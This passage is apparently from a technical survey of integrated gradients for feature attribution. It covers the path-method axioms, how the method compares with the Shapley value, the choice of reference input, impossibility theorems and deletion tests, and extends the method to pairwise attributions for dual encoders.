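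Lerma and Lucas describe their path as monotone, which is true only when the bend is small. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), for example, x₁ falls below zero before it rises to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave a similar example that is always monotone, so the objection still holds. Lerma and Lucas called their own example artificial and thought that giving up straight lines would need some justification.

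Serial cost sharing, one of the methods that Friedman derives from a path, is a more natural example. It raises all demands from zero at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its final value. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the path runs diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up. Equal demands stay equal along the path, so the method preserves symmetry. But for F = x₁x₂, it attributes ½ to x₁ and 1½ to x₂, while integrated gradients attributes 1 to each.

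Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom. If F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the reference input and the actual input must also swap their attributions. This doesn't determine a unique method either, because a method can satisfy the axiom and still use a corner path for one particular pair of inputs, the mirror image of that path for the swapped pair, and the straight line everywhere else.

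### Changing the units of a feature

The missing axiom is affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is expressed on a different linear scale and the model is adjusted to match. Suppose a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, with a reference value of 50 and an actual value of 68. An engineer changes it to accept Celsius, so the values become 10 and 20, and the model converts them back to Fahrenheit before doing anything else. The temperatures and outputs are unchanged, so the attribution to temperature should be too.

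Serial cost sharing fails this test. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it attributes ½ to each input. If we record x₂ in a unit half as large, its value becomes 2 and the function becomes x₁x₂/2. The path now goes through (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the attributions change to (¼, ¾).

Affine scale invariance and symmetry together require the path to be a straight line. We can rescale every feature that changes so that it goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this does not affect the attributions, so the path from all zeros to all ones determines the path for every other pair of inputs. Symmetry requires all features to have equal values at each point on that path, which makes it straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

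The theorem assumes that the path depends only on the two inputs. To reduce noise in the attributions, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead adapts the path to the network, and it argues that the resulting method preserves symmetry. But if the path depends on the network, the sum of two networks may have a different path from either one, so linearity can fail. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats the view that other paths satisfy all the original axioms except possibly symmetry, but linearity is guaranteed only if the path does not depend on the network.

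Recent work also treats the path as the main open choice. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, under its axioms, the path determines how to divide the credit along it. It derives the path and the reference input from a generative model instead of specifying them by hand. A forum post, *Interpretability*, defends the straight-line path by requiring attributions to be consistent under changes of coordinates. Its proof relies on Friedman's theorem, which does not cover neural networks without an extra axiom such as non-decreasing positivity.

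### Comparison with the Shapley value

Among methods that use one path, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Methods that average over several paths can also satisfy both, and the best known of these is the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches from its reference value to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

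The Shapley value averages a feature's attribution over every order in which the features can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their input values. Each order corresponds to a corner path, so with n features the Shapley value is an average of n! path methods. It satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it satisfies their axioms if averaging over paths is allowed.

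Sarpong and Commey describe path methods as the continuous analogue of this kind of averaging. If each feature's change is divided into a thousand small steps and all the steps are shuffled together, then in a typical order every feature is about equally far along at any moment, so the path stays close to the straight line. For smooth functions, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradients attribution as the steps shrink.

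Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree. In the 2017 paper's example, F = min(x₁, x₂), the reference input is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line between them, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). In the Shapley calculation, switching the first feature to its actual value leaves the output at 0, and switching the second raises it to 1. This is true in either order, so averaging over both orders gives (½, ½).

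Sundararajan and colleagues considered it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer. An argument for (1, 0) is that x₁ is the bottleneck, so a small change in x₂ would not affect the output. But removing either feature would make the output 0, which supports (½, ½). The Shapley value is also more stable here, because it still divides the credit equally when x₂ drops just below x₁. Integrated gradients then moves all the credit from one feature to the other, as it did with the maximum earlier.

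Products of powers, or monomials, show another difference. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ with a reference input of zeros, the derivative for x₁ at the point α along the line, multiplied by the distance x₁, is

a × αᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ × x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ.

The average of αᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/(a + b), so x₁ receives the fraction a/(a + b) of the product, which is the monomial rule. The Shapley value instead gives each feature half of the product, even for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, because the product is zero until both features have switched from their baseline values to their input values.

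How we measure a feature determines its exponent, and therefore the split under the monomial rule. The volume of a box with a square base is side² × height. Integrated gradients attributes two thirds of the volume to the side and one third to the height. If the model receives the area of the base instead of the side, the volume is area × height, and each feature gets half. The Shapley value gives half in both cases, because it uses only the reference value and the actual value of each feature. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this discrepancy, since squaring a length is not a linear change of scale.

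Integrated gradients takes less computation than switching features one at a time. The 2017 paper considers an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. Evaluating one order of switching takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000! possible orders. Integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. The paper also warns that partly switched inputs may look unlike anything in the training data, which could distort the attributions.

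### Other axioms that single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved three further characterisations that do not assume a single path from the start. Each one needs an axiom that the Shapley value does not satisfy.

**Proportionality** requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the reference input is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. The idea comes from investment, where a return that depends only on the total invested should be shared in proportion to each investor's stake. For example, suppose two people invest 1 and 3 in a fund that pays out whatever exceeds 3, so F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) and the payout is 1. Integrated gradients divides it as (¼, ¾), in proportion to the stakes, but the Shapley value gives (½, ½) because neither stake would earn anything alone.

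**Symmetric monotonicity** compares attributions per unit of change, meaning a feature's attribution divided by the change in its value. Suppose the derivative of one function with respect to feature i is no larger than the derivative of another function with respect to feature j everywhere between the two inputs. Then i's attribution per unit of change in the first function must be no larger than j's in the second. A feature whose value does not change must receive zero attribution.

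For example, this determines how the output of x₁x₂ is divided between its two features. Let the reference input be (0, 0) and the actual input (1, 3). The derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, and so is the derivative of ½x₂² with respect to x₂. The attribution per unit of change must therefore be the same for x₁ in the first function as for x₂ in the second. In ½x₂², x₂ is the only feature, so it receives the whole output of 4.5 for a change of three units, or 1.5 per unit. In x₁x₂, x₁ changes by one unit, so it must receive 1.5, half of the output of 3. The general proof applies the same step to one monomial after another.

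The **monomial rule** can also serve as an axiom. A smooth function can often be written as an infinite sum of monomials, its Taylor series. If the attributions for the partial sums approach those for the full function as terms are added, the rule determines the full function's attributions. This works only where the series converges. For a sigmoid, a common smooth unit in networks, the series around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π.

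The table lists the axioms in each characterisation and the requirement that excludes the Shapley value.

| Characterisation | Axioms | Excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance, a single path | A single path |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
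| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | Monomial rule, continuity under Taylor approximation | Monomial rule |

For ReLU networks, the characterisation by symmetric monotonicity also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that compares small finite changes instead of derivatives.

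### How compelling the deciding axioms are

The axioms that both methods satisfy are fairly easy to defend. Economists sometimes give up sensitivity(b) because a price can serve other aims, such as equal access. For example, a postal service that charges the same for rural and urban letters makes city customers pay for costs they did not cause. That reason doesn't apply to an attribution, which is meant only to report influence. Non-decreasing positivity is also hard to reject, because a negative attribution would be misleading for a feature whose change could never have lowered the output. Affine scale invariance is most persuasive for quantities with arbitrary units, such as temperatures, and matters less for pixels, which already share a scale.

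The requirements that exclude the Shapley value are more debatable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using a single path because it takes little computation, which is a good practical reason but doesn't show that the resulting attributions are more accurate. They also concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. A network's features often differ in kind, unlike the dollars in a shared cost.

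Symmetric monotonicity includes proportionality as a special case, although it looks more general. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, all the derivatives are equal, so the axiom requires all the attributions per unit to be equal too. The Shapley value satisfies the weaker version of the axiom, which compares the same feature in two functions, and fails only when the comparison is between different features. The monomial rule comes close to assuming the result, because it prescribes the attributions that integrated gradients gives for monomials, the building blocks of smooth functions.

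The disagreement arises because integrated gradients treats a feature as an amount that grows gradually along with the others, while the Shapley value treats it as either absent or fully present. The gradual view suits the brightness of a pixel better than a word, which is either in a sentence or not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best. They cite a result by Friedman and Moulin that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and suggest using the deciding axioms to identify the settings in which integrated gradients is preferable.

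## Choosing a reference input and the limits of what attributions show

### What the reference input decides

The axioms govern how to divide a change in output, but the user must first choose a reference input for measuring that change. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any reference input, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit reference input as an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. For example, comparing a patient with a healthy person answers a different question from comparing the same patient with the average patient on the ward, and both questions can be worth asking.

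Whatever the reference input, a feature that has the same value in both inputs receives zero attribution, because the factor xᵢ − rᵢ in the formula is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. If the reference input is a black image, the bird's black pixels receive zero attribution, even if the network relies on them.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a medical version of the problem. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros attributes none of the predicted risk to it. Suppose the predicted risk is (g − 5)², where g is the blood sugar level and 5 is healthy. For a patient at 0, the attribution to blood sugar is 0 with a reference value of 0, and 25 with a reference value of 5.

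Sundararajan and colleagues accepted this behaviour, reasoning that a method should not highlight missing features. That defence works only if the reference value means "missing", but a black pixel can belong to an object as easily as to an empty background. In transformers, *LIG* (2026) tries using a token's own vector as the reference when measuring what flows into that token. The token's contribution to itself is then zero by construction, so the paper needs a second calculation, starting from zeros, to help estimate it.

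*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) still defends an input of zeros, arguing that people who describe a picture implicitly compare it with a black one. This argument depends on how the data are encoded. If a program first shifts every feature to have an average of zero, an input of zeros is an average input, not an empty one. Cui and Fan also observe that an object detector reports boxes and class scores even for a black image. The attributions then account for the difference from those scores, which may be far from zero.

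### Using several reference inputs

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single-colour reference image. One is the image that differs most from the original, with dark pixels turned white and light pixels turned black. It lets every pixel receive credit, but it contains so much information about the original that it cannot represent missing information. A blurred copy represents missing information better, but blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so edges and fine texture receive more credit. An image of random noise is not biased towards any colour, but some of its pixels will match the original by chance.

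Averaging over many reference inputs reduces the effect of chance matches. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, usually draws the reference inputs from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r))].

Here E is the average over randomly chosen training examples r and random positions α between 0 and 1. A black pixel now receives credit from every comparison with an image in which that pixel is not black. Completeness now means that the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output for the reference inputs, which is how far this image's score lies above or below the average.

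Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to reach the same accuracy, because it averages over reference images as well as positions along the path. The user also has to choose a distribution of reference inputs instead of a single one. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often attributes too much to irrelevant background. This is probably because a photograph's background differs from the backgrounds of most training images, so it contributes to many of the comparisons.

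With text, a reference input must also have the same length as the actual input, because the method compares the two position by position. *XU-RS* (2026) applies expected gradients to a language model that answers medical questions, using other questions from the training data as reference inputs. It treats the same positions as padding in the reference prompt as in the original prompt. This can give the reference prompt a different output than it would have with its own padding, so the researchers measure that difference separately.

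### Noisy gradients and altered paths

Attributions for images often look speckled, with high values on pixels that seem irrelevant. Researchers generally blame sharp fluctuations in the gradient, which can differ greatly between two nearly identical images. Integrated gradients adds up these fluctuations along the line from the reference image to the input. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that most of the rise in an image classifier's output occurred close to the black reference image, so very dark images determined much of the result.

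SmoothGrad, an older remedy, averages the attributions for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. The maps look cleaner, but Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that some of the smoothness may come from the noise. Independent noise in each pixel breaks the natural similarity between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer use one pixel to represent those around it.

Other remedies change the path. Blurred integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, which avoids the dark images between black and the photograph. A pixel's brightness can rise and then fall along this path, so the method loses the guarantees that hold for monotone paths, such as zero credit for a pixel that starts and ends at the same value.

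Guided integrated gradients keeps the usual reference input but changes the least important pixels first. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, this reduces the noise outside the flower pot that the network has recognised. However, the method may not preserve linearity, as discussed earlier. It also keeps the blind spot, because a pixel with the same value in the reference and the input never changes along the path and so receives no attribution.

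### Reference inputs for language models

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compares four reference inputs for a text classifier built on the transformer RoBERTa, which scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The reference inputs replace the words with zero vectors, padding tokens, the average token vector, or mask tokens, which are placeholders for hidden words that the model learns to guess in training.

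All four reference inputs gave similar results when the researchers removed the highest-ranked words and measured the change in output, but mask tokens were consistently the worst. The researchers preferred zeros, mainly because they gave the model output closest to zero for most text lengths. They also recommended using 300 steps to approximate the integral.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead recommends the mask token for its own system, a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens at every position. For such a model, a mask means that the position carries no information. The difference in training may explain the disagreement. RoBERTa was also trained on masked words, but only a small share of each text was masked, so a text made entirely of masks would be unlike its training data.

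Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which predict the next token and never learn a symbol for a missing word. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined integrated gradients on such a model, using zeros as the reference input. About 1% of the way along the line from zeros to the actual input, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. The researchers trace this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct attention to the earliest positions whatever they contain. Further along, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. As a result, the attributions obscured "Columbia", the word the researchers considered decisive for the prediction "liberal".

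Liu and colleagues also tested six models on two datasets by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measuring how far the probability of the correct token fell. Integrated gradients came first in only one of the twelve combinations, and it took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. On one dataset with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, integrated gradients scored 0.69, compared with 1.12 for gradient times input and 0.23 for a random ranking.

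These results are a serious warning about using zeros as the reference input in autoregressive models, but the researchers didn't test the method at its best. They used only 20 steps, which may be too few where gradients change quickly. In the "Columbia" example, they also ranked tokens by the length of each token's attribution vector, which discards the signs that completeness depends on. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language models and vision-language models.

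No reference input suits every model. The best-supported choice is an input that the model learned to treat as missing information, if one exists. Otherwise, it helps to try several reference inputs and check whether the conclusion stays the same. Dual encoders need a reference for each of the two inputs they compare.

### Small changes in the input

Attributions can also change when the reference input stays the same and the actual input moves slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues found a limit on this for smooth functions. Suppose the partial derivative for feature i never exceeds M in size, and the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two points. If the feature's possible values span a range of width w, then moving the input by a distance d changes its attribution by at most

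(M + wL/2) × d.

The M term covers the change in the feature's distance from its reference value. The other term covers the change in the average gradient. It is divided by 2 because a point halfway along the line moves half as far as the input does, and that is also the average over the whole line.

Networks with ReLUs or maximums may have no such limit, because their gradients can jump. In the earlier example of the maximum of two features, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) shifted all the credit from one feature to the other. Replacing the maximum with a smooth curve restores the limit, but if the curve follows the maximum closely, L is very large and the guarantee is weak. A user can check for this problem by repeating the calculation on slightly altered copies of the input.

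Correlated features can also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when the correlation is strong, no full ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across similar models.

### What an attribution implies about nearby inputs

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Two functions of a single feature show why this is unsafe:

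F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x².

The functions F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases when the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. However, raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises F to 1.1 and lowers G to 0.88, because G peaks at x = 0.75 and is falling by x = 1. The attribution equals the total change between the baseline and the input, but it doesn't show whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

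Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. The theorems need only a weak form of linearity. It requires that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would give it.

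The theorems rest on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary within an interval around its actual value, and at least some of the reference values lie outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the actual input. For example, if a model depends on only one feature, that feature's attribution is the output at the actual value minus the output at the reference value. The behaviour near the actual value determines only the first of these outputs, so the second can be chosen to produce any attribution.

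For example, a model can have an attribution of −5 at x = 1 even though raising x there would raise its output. Suppose the output falls in a straight line from 6 at the reference value x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, and equals x from there upwards. The output at x = 1 is 1, so the attribution is 1 − 6 = −5.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on tests that use only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. A test's lowest success rate among models whose output rises and its lowest among models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

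This rules out several common inferences unless the user knows more about the model:

- A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output. A rejected loan applicant therefore cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower some figure in the application.
- An attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. F = x(1 − x) gives zero at x = 1 with a reference value of 0, although its slope there is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of survival.
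- A large attribution does not imply that the output is sensitive to small changes in the feature. A doctor therefore cannot use it to establish whether a small change to a watermark on an X-ray would affect the diagnosis.

The plain gradient does better than integrated gradients on the narrowest of these questions. If the interval is small enough, the gradient can separate models that respond to the feature from models that barely do. Integrated gradients can fail however small the interval is, because its result also depends on how the model behaves far from the interval, near the reference input.

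### How far the theorems apply in practice

The theorems concern the worst model in a large class, and the problem may be less severe in trained models. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it is common. They first studied simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the reference inputs, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

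They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output changed and in which direction. In almost all the experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these results about as well as random guessing. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

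The image results are less damaging than they look, because each question concerned a single pixel and few users need to know what happens when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The results for tables matter more, since people do ask about individual features such as a credit score.

Attributions still divide the difference in output between two particular inputs, such as the data of two insurance customers, among the input features. They describe the whole distance between the two cases, and the theorems do not contradict this. In a linear model, the attribution also gives the direction of change, because the slope is the same everywhere.

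To answer questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. Any noticeable response then extends over a range of feature values, so random samples are likely to find it. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, five random samples detect it with 92% probability and no false alarms.

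The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, a detection rate above 90% is estimated to take about 20,000 runs. Direct testing therefore suits specific questions about a few features, and attributions can help decide which features to test.

### The dispute over deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often compare attribution methods using the removal test described earlier, called a deletion test, which replaces the features with the highest attributions first. An insertion test starts with an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the same features first, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Neither test needs a person to mark the right answer, which Sarpong and Commey count as an advantage. Later work also applies deletion tests to CLIP.

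The result of a deletion test depends on the value that replaces the deleted features. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose F = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 10). Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 10, so methods that rank x₂ first, such as integrated gradients, score better. If the test instead adds a little noise to a feature, the output changes in proportion to that feature's coefficient, so plain gradients score better because they rank x₁ first.

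Such a test can therefore favor methods that share its assumptions. Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this when a blurred reference input did especially well in a test that deleted pixels by blurring them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that directly measures the effect of zeroing features should, in theory, get the best possible score when the test measures the change in probability.

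Another problem is that the altered images look unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. The network even made confident predictions for most images made entirely of replacement values.

Researchers disagree about whether the insertion or the deletion test is less reliable. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) prioritises insertion because small changes can fool a network and distort deletion scores. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were more stable, but that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. The stable insertion rankings may therefore reflect only how quickly each method restores a recognisable image.

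One proposed solution is to delete the pixels from the training images too and train a new network, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests a different network, which can rely on different features. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a network that uses only one of two strongly correlated features. If researchers delete that feature, the new network can learn to use the other and perform just as well, which makes a correct attribution look wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues also point out that integrated gradients runs the network on unfamiliar images along the path, so anyone who rejects deletion tests for using unfamiliar images has reason to doubt integrated gradients too.

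Researchers can check an attribution method by planting a clue in the data and seeing whether the method highlights it. Sturmfels and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner revealed the digit, and confirmed that their network relied heavily on that corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector highlighted the digit's outline, which looks more plausible to a person but does not show what the network had learned.

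## Extending integrated gradients to two inputs

### What a joined input hides

Integrated gradients works unchanged on a model with two inputs. The user puts the features of both inputs into one vector, chooses a reference input for each, and applies the usual formula. The attributions satisfy the same axioms as with one input. But each attribution belongs to a single feature, so the attributions don't show which feature of one input the model matched with which feature of the other.

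Two small models show how much this leaves out. Each takes two inputs, x and y, with two features apiece:

f₁(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ and f₂(x, y) = x₁y₂ + x₂y₁.

The model f₁ multiplies features in the same position, and f₂ multiplies features in opposite positions. Suppose all four features are 1 and all the reference values are 0, so both models give a score of 2. At the point α on the line, every feature equals α. Each partial derivative is the value of one other feature, so it also equals α, and its average along the line is ½. Integrated gradients therefore assigns ½ to each of the four features in both models, although the models pair the features differently. The Shapley value also assigns ½ to each feature.

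Something similar can happen within a single input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low otherwise. With a reference input of zeros, integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both features are on as when both are off, even though the features cancel each other's effects only when both are on. The paper's method, integrated Hessians, distinguishes the two cases by scoring pairs of features within one input.

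Integrated gradients runs on f₁ and f₂, and its attributions add up correctly. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) therefore go too far in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* when they write that the method is not applicable to dual encoders. Opitz and colleagues make the more defensible claim that attributions to single features are not sufficient for similarity models.

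### The mixed difference

Credit for pairs has to come from a quantity that depends on both inputs jointly. Möller and colleagues start from the mixed difference, which combines four scores:

M = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b).

Here r_a and r_b are the reference inputs for a and b. The formula is easier to read when regrouped:

M = [f(a, b) − f(r_a, b)] − [f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b)].

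The first bracket is the change in score when a replaces its reference while the other input is b. The second bracket is the change in score from the same replacement while the other input is neutral. If the two changes are equal, the effect of a does not depend on b, and M is zero.

For example, let f(x, y) = 4 + x² + 3y + 2xy, with actual values of 1 and reference values of 0. The four scores are 10, 7, 5 and 4, so M = 10 − 7 − 5 + 4 = 2, which is the value of 2xy, the only term that contains both inputs. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise, M = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when both are on. This negative value reflects the cancellation that integrated gradients did not show.

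The 2023 paper writes the second score as f(b, r_a) instead of f(r_a, b). The two are equal in a Siamese model, where input order does not matter, but f(b, r_a) does not work for CLIP, which cannot put a caption through its image encoder. The later paper on CLIP by Moeller and colleagues uses the general form, f(r_a, b).

Möller and colleagues present the mixed difference as an ansatz, a starting assumption that proves its worth by where it leads. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, provide an independent reason for it. They look for a full account of what each feature contributes alone and what each group of features contributes beyond that, and they prove that only one account meets four requirements:

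- The contributions add up to the change in output.
- A group that contains a feature with no effect has no interaction.
- A group also has no interaction if changing its features never changes the output while all other features stay at their reference values.
- Adding a function in which a group has no interaction leaves that group's interaction as it was.

With two features, this account splits the change in output into the effect of each feature alone and an interaction, which has the form of M. Treating each whole input as one feature gives the mixed difference for a two-input model. In the example above, the score rises by 6, of which x alone contributes 1, y alone contributes 3, and their interaction contributes 2.

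### From four scores to a double integral

The mixed difference M is a single number for the whole pair of inputs. To divide it among pairs of features, Möller and colleagues apply the idea behind integrated gradients twice. The single-input method turns a difference between two outputs into an integral of a first derivative. M is a difference between two such differences, so it becomes a double integral of a second derivative.

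First, hold a and r_a fixed and let the second input vary. Write

D(y) = f(a, y) − f(r_a, y),

so that M = D(b) − D(r_b). This is an ordinary difference between two outputs of one function. Integrating along the straight line y(β) = r_b + β(b − r_b) gives

M = Σⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂yⱼ (y(β)) dβ.

The derivative inside the integral is again a difference, between ∂f/∂yⱼ with a as the first input and ∂f/∂yⱼ with r_a as the first input. It can be integrated in the same way along x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a). The result is

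M = Σᵢⱼ (a − r_a)ᵢ (b − r_b)ⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ (x(α), y(β)) dα dβ.

The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ is the rate at which the effect of xᵢ on the score changes as yⱼ changes. For 2xy it is 2 everywhere, and for x² and 3y it is 0. Each term of the sum involves one feature from each input, so it can serve as the credit for that pair. For f₁ and f₂, with rows for x and columns for y, the terms are

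f₁: [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and f₂: [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

(The first inner bracket is the first row.) The matrices show the opposite pairings that the four halves concealed.

The positions α and β vary independently, so the double integral covers every combination of them, including points where a is close to its actual value and b is still close to its reference. Integrated gradients on a joined vector has only one α, so both inputs are always the same fraction of the way from their references to their actual values.

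### Integrated Jacobians and the attribution matrix

Evaluating this formula directly would require second derivatives at a whole grid of points. In a dual encoder, first derivatives are enough. Let g be the encoder for the first input and h the encoder for the second. In a Siamese model they are the same function. The score is

f(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) hₖ(y),

where k runs over the numbers in the embeddings. Since gₖ does not involve y and hₖ does not involve x, the mixed second derivative is a sum of products of first derivatives:

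∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂xᵢ × ∂hₖ/∂yⱼ.

Along the two lines, the first factor depends only on α and the second only on β. The average of their product over all combinations of α and β is therefore the product of their averages, so each encoder can be averaged separately. For example, the average of αβ is ½ × ½ = ¼.

The first derivatives of an encoder form a table called the Jacobian, with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each input feature. Averaging the Jacobian along the line from the reference input to the actual input gives the integrated Jacobian:

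(J_a)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ/∂xᵢ (x(α)) dα.

The integrated Jacobian J_b has the same form, with h and the line for b. The attribution matrix is then

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ.

The factor (J_aᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ is the dot product of column i of J_a with column j of J_b. The other two factors are the differences between the two features and their reference values, as in the single-input formula.

We can also read the matrix without derivatives. Multiply column i of J_a by the distance (a − r_a)ᵢ and call the result cᵢ. Each number in cᵢ is the ordinary integrated gradients attribution of one embedding number to feature i. By completeness, the vectors cᵢ for all the features add up to g(a) − g(r_a), the change in the embedding. Define dⱼ in the same way for b. Then

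Aᵢⱼ = cᵢ · dⱼ.

The vectors cᵢ and dⱼ divide the change in each embedding among the features. They replace the separate word contributions, which a real encoder doesn't have.

This reading also confirms the total. Adding up all the dot products gives

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ = (g(a) − g(r_a)) · (h(b) − h(r_b)),

and multiplying out the right-hand side gives the four scores in M.

Cosine similarity fits the same derivation, because dividing an embedding by its length involves only one input, so it can count as the last step of that input's encoder. But Moeller and colleagues point out that the separation fails if the encoders exchange information, as they do in models that process both inputs together.

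In a transformer, a single feature is one number in a token's vector, which is too small a unit to interpret. If two texts have 10 and 12 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers, the full matrix has about 71 million entries. Because the entries are additive, we can sum those for each pair of tokens, which leaves a 10 by 12 table. For CLIP, the same summation gives one number for each pair of a token and an image patch, a small square of the picture. Adding up the numbers for the tokens in a phrase gives a map of that phrase over the image.

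### When the entries add up to the score

The entries always add up to the mixed difference, apart from the small error of computing the integrals numerically. They add up to the score f(a, b) only if the other three terms in M cancel, which means

f(r_a, b) + f(a, r_b) = f(r_a, r_b).

The entries add up to f(a, b) when the three scores involving a reference input are all zero, as they are when the encoders turn both reference inputs into zero vectors. Otherwise the total can differ noticeably from f(a, b). For example, if f(a, b) = 0.8, f(r_a, b) = 0.1, f(a, r_b) = 0.2 and f(r_a, r_b) = 0.1, the entries add up to 0.6.

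The 2023 paper adjusts the model so that the three scores are zero, whereas the CLIP paper assumes they are close to zero and writes the result as an approximation. Shankar and colleagues also give the formula with an approximation sign, but later state that the entries sum to the similarity by definition. A user can check whether the scores are close to zero by running the encoders on the two reference inputs and computing the scores, which takes very little compute.

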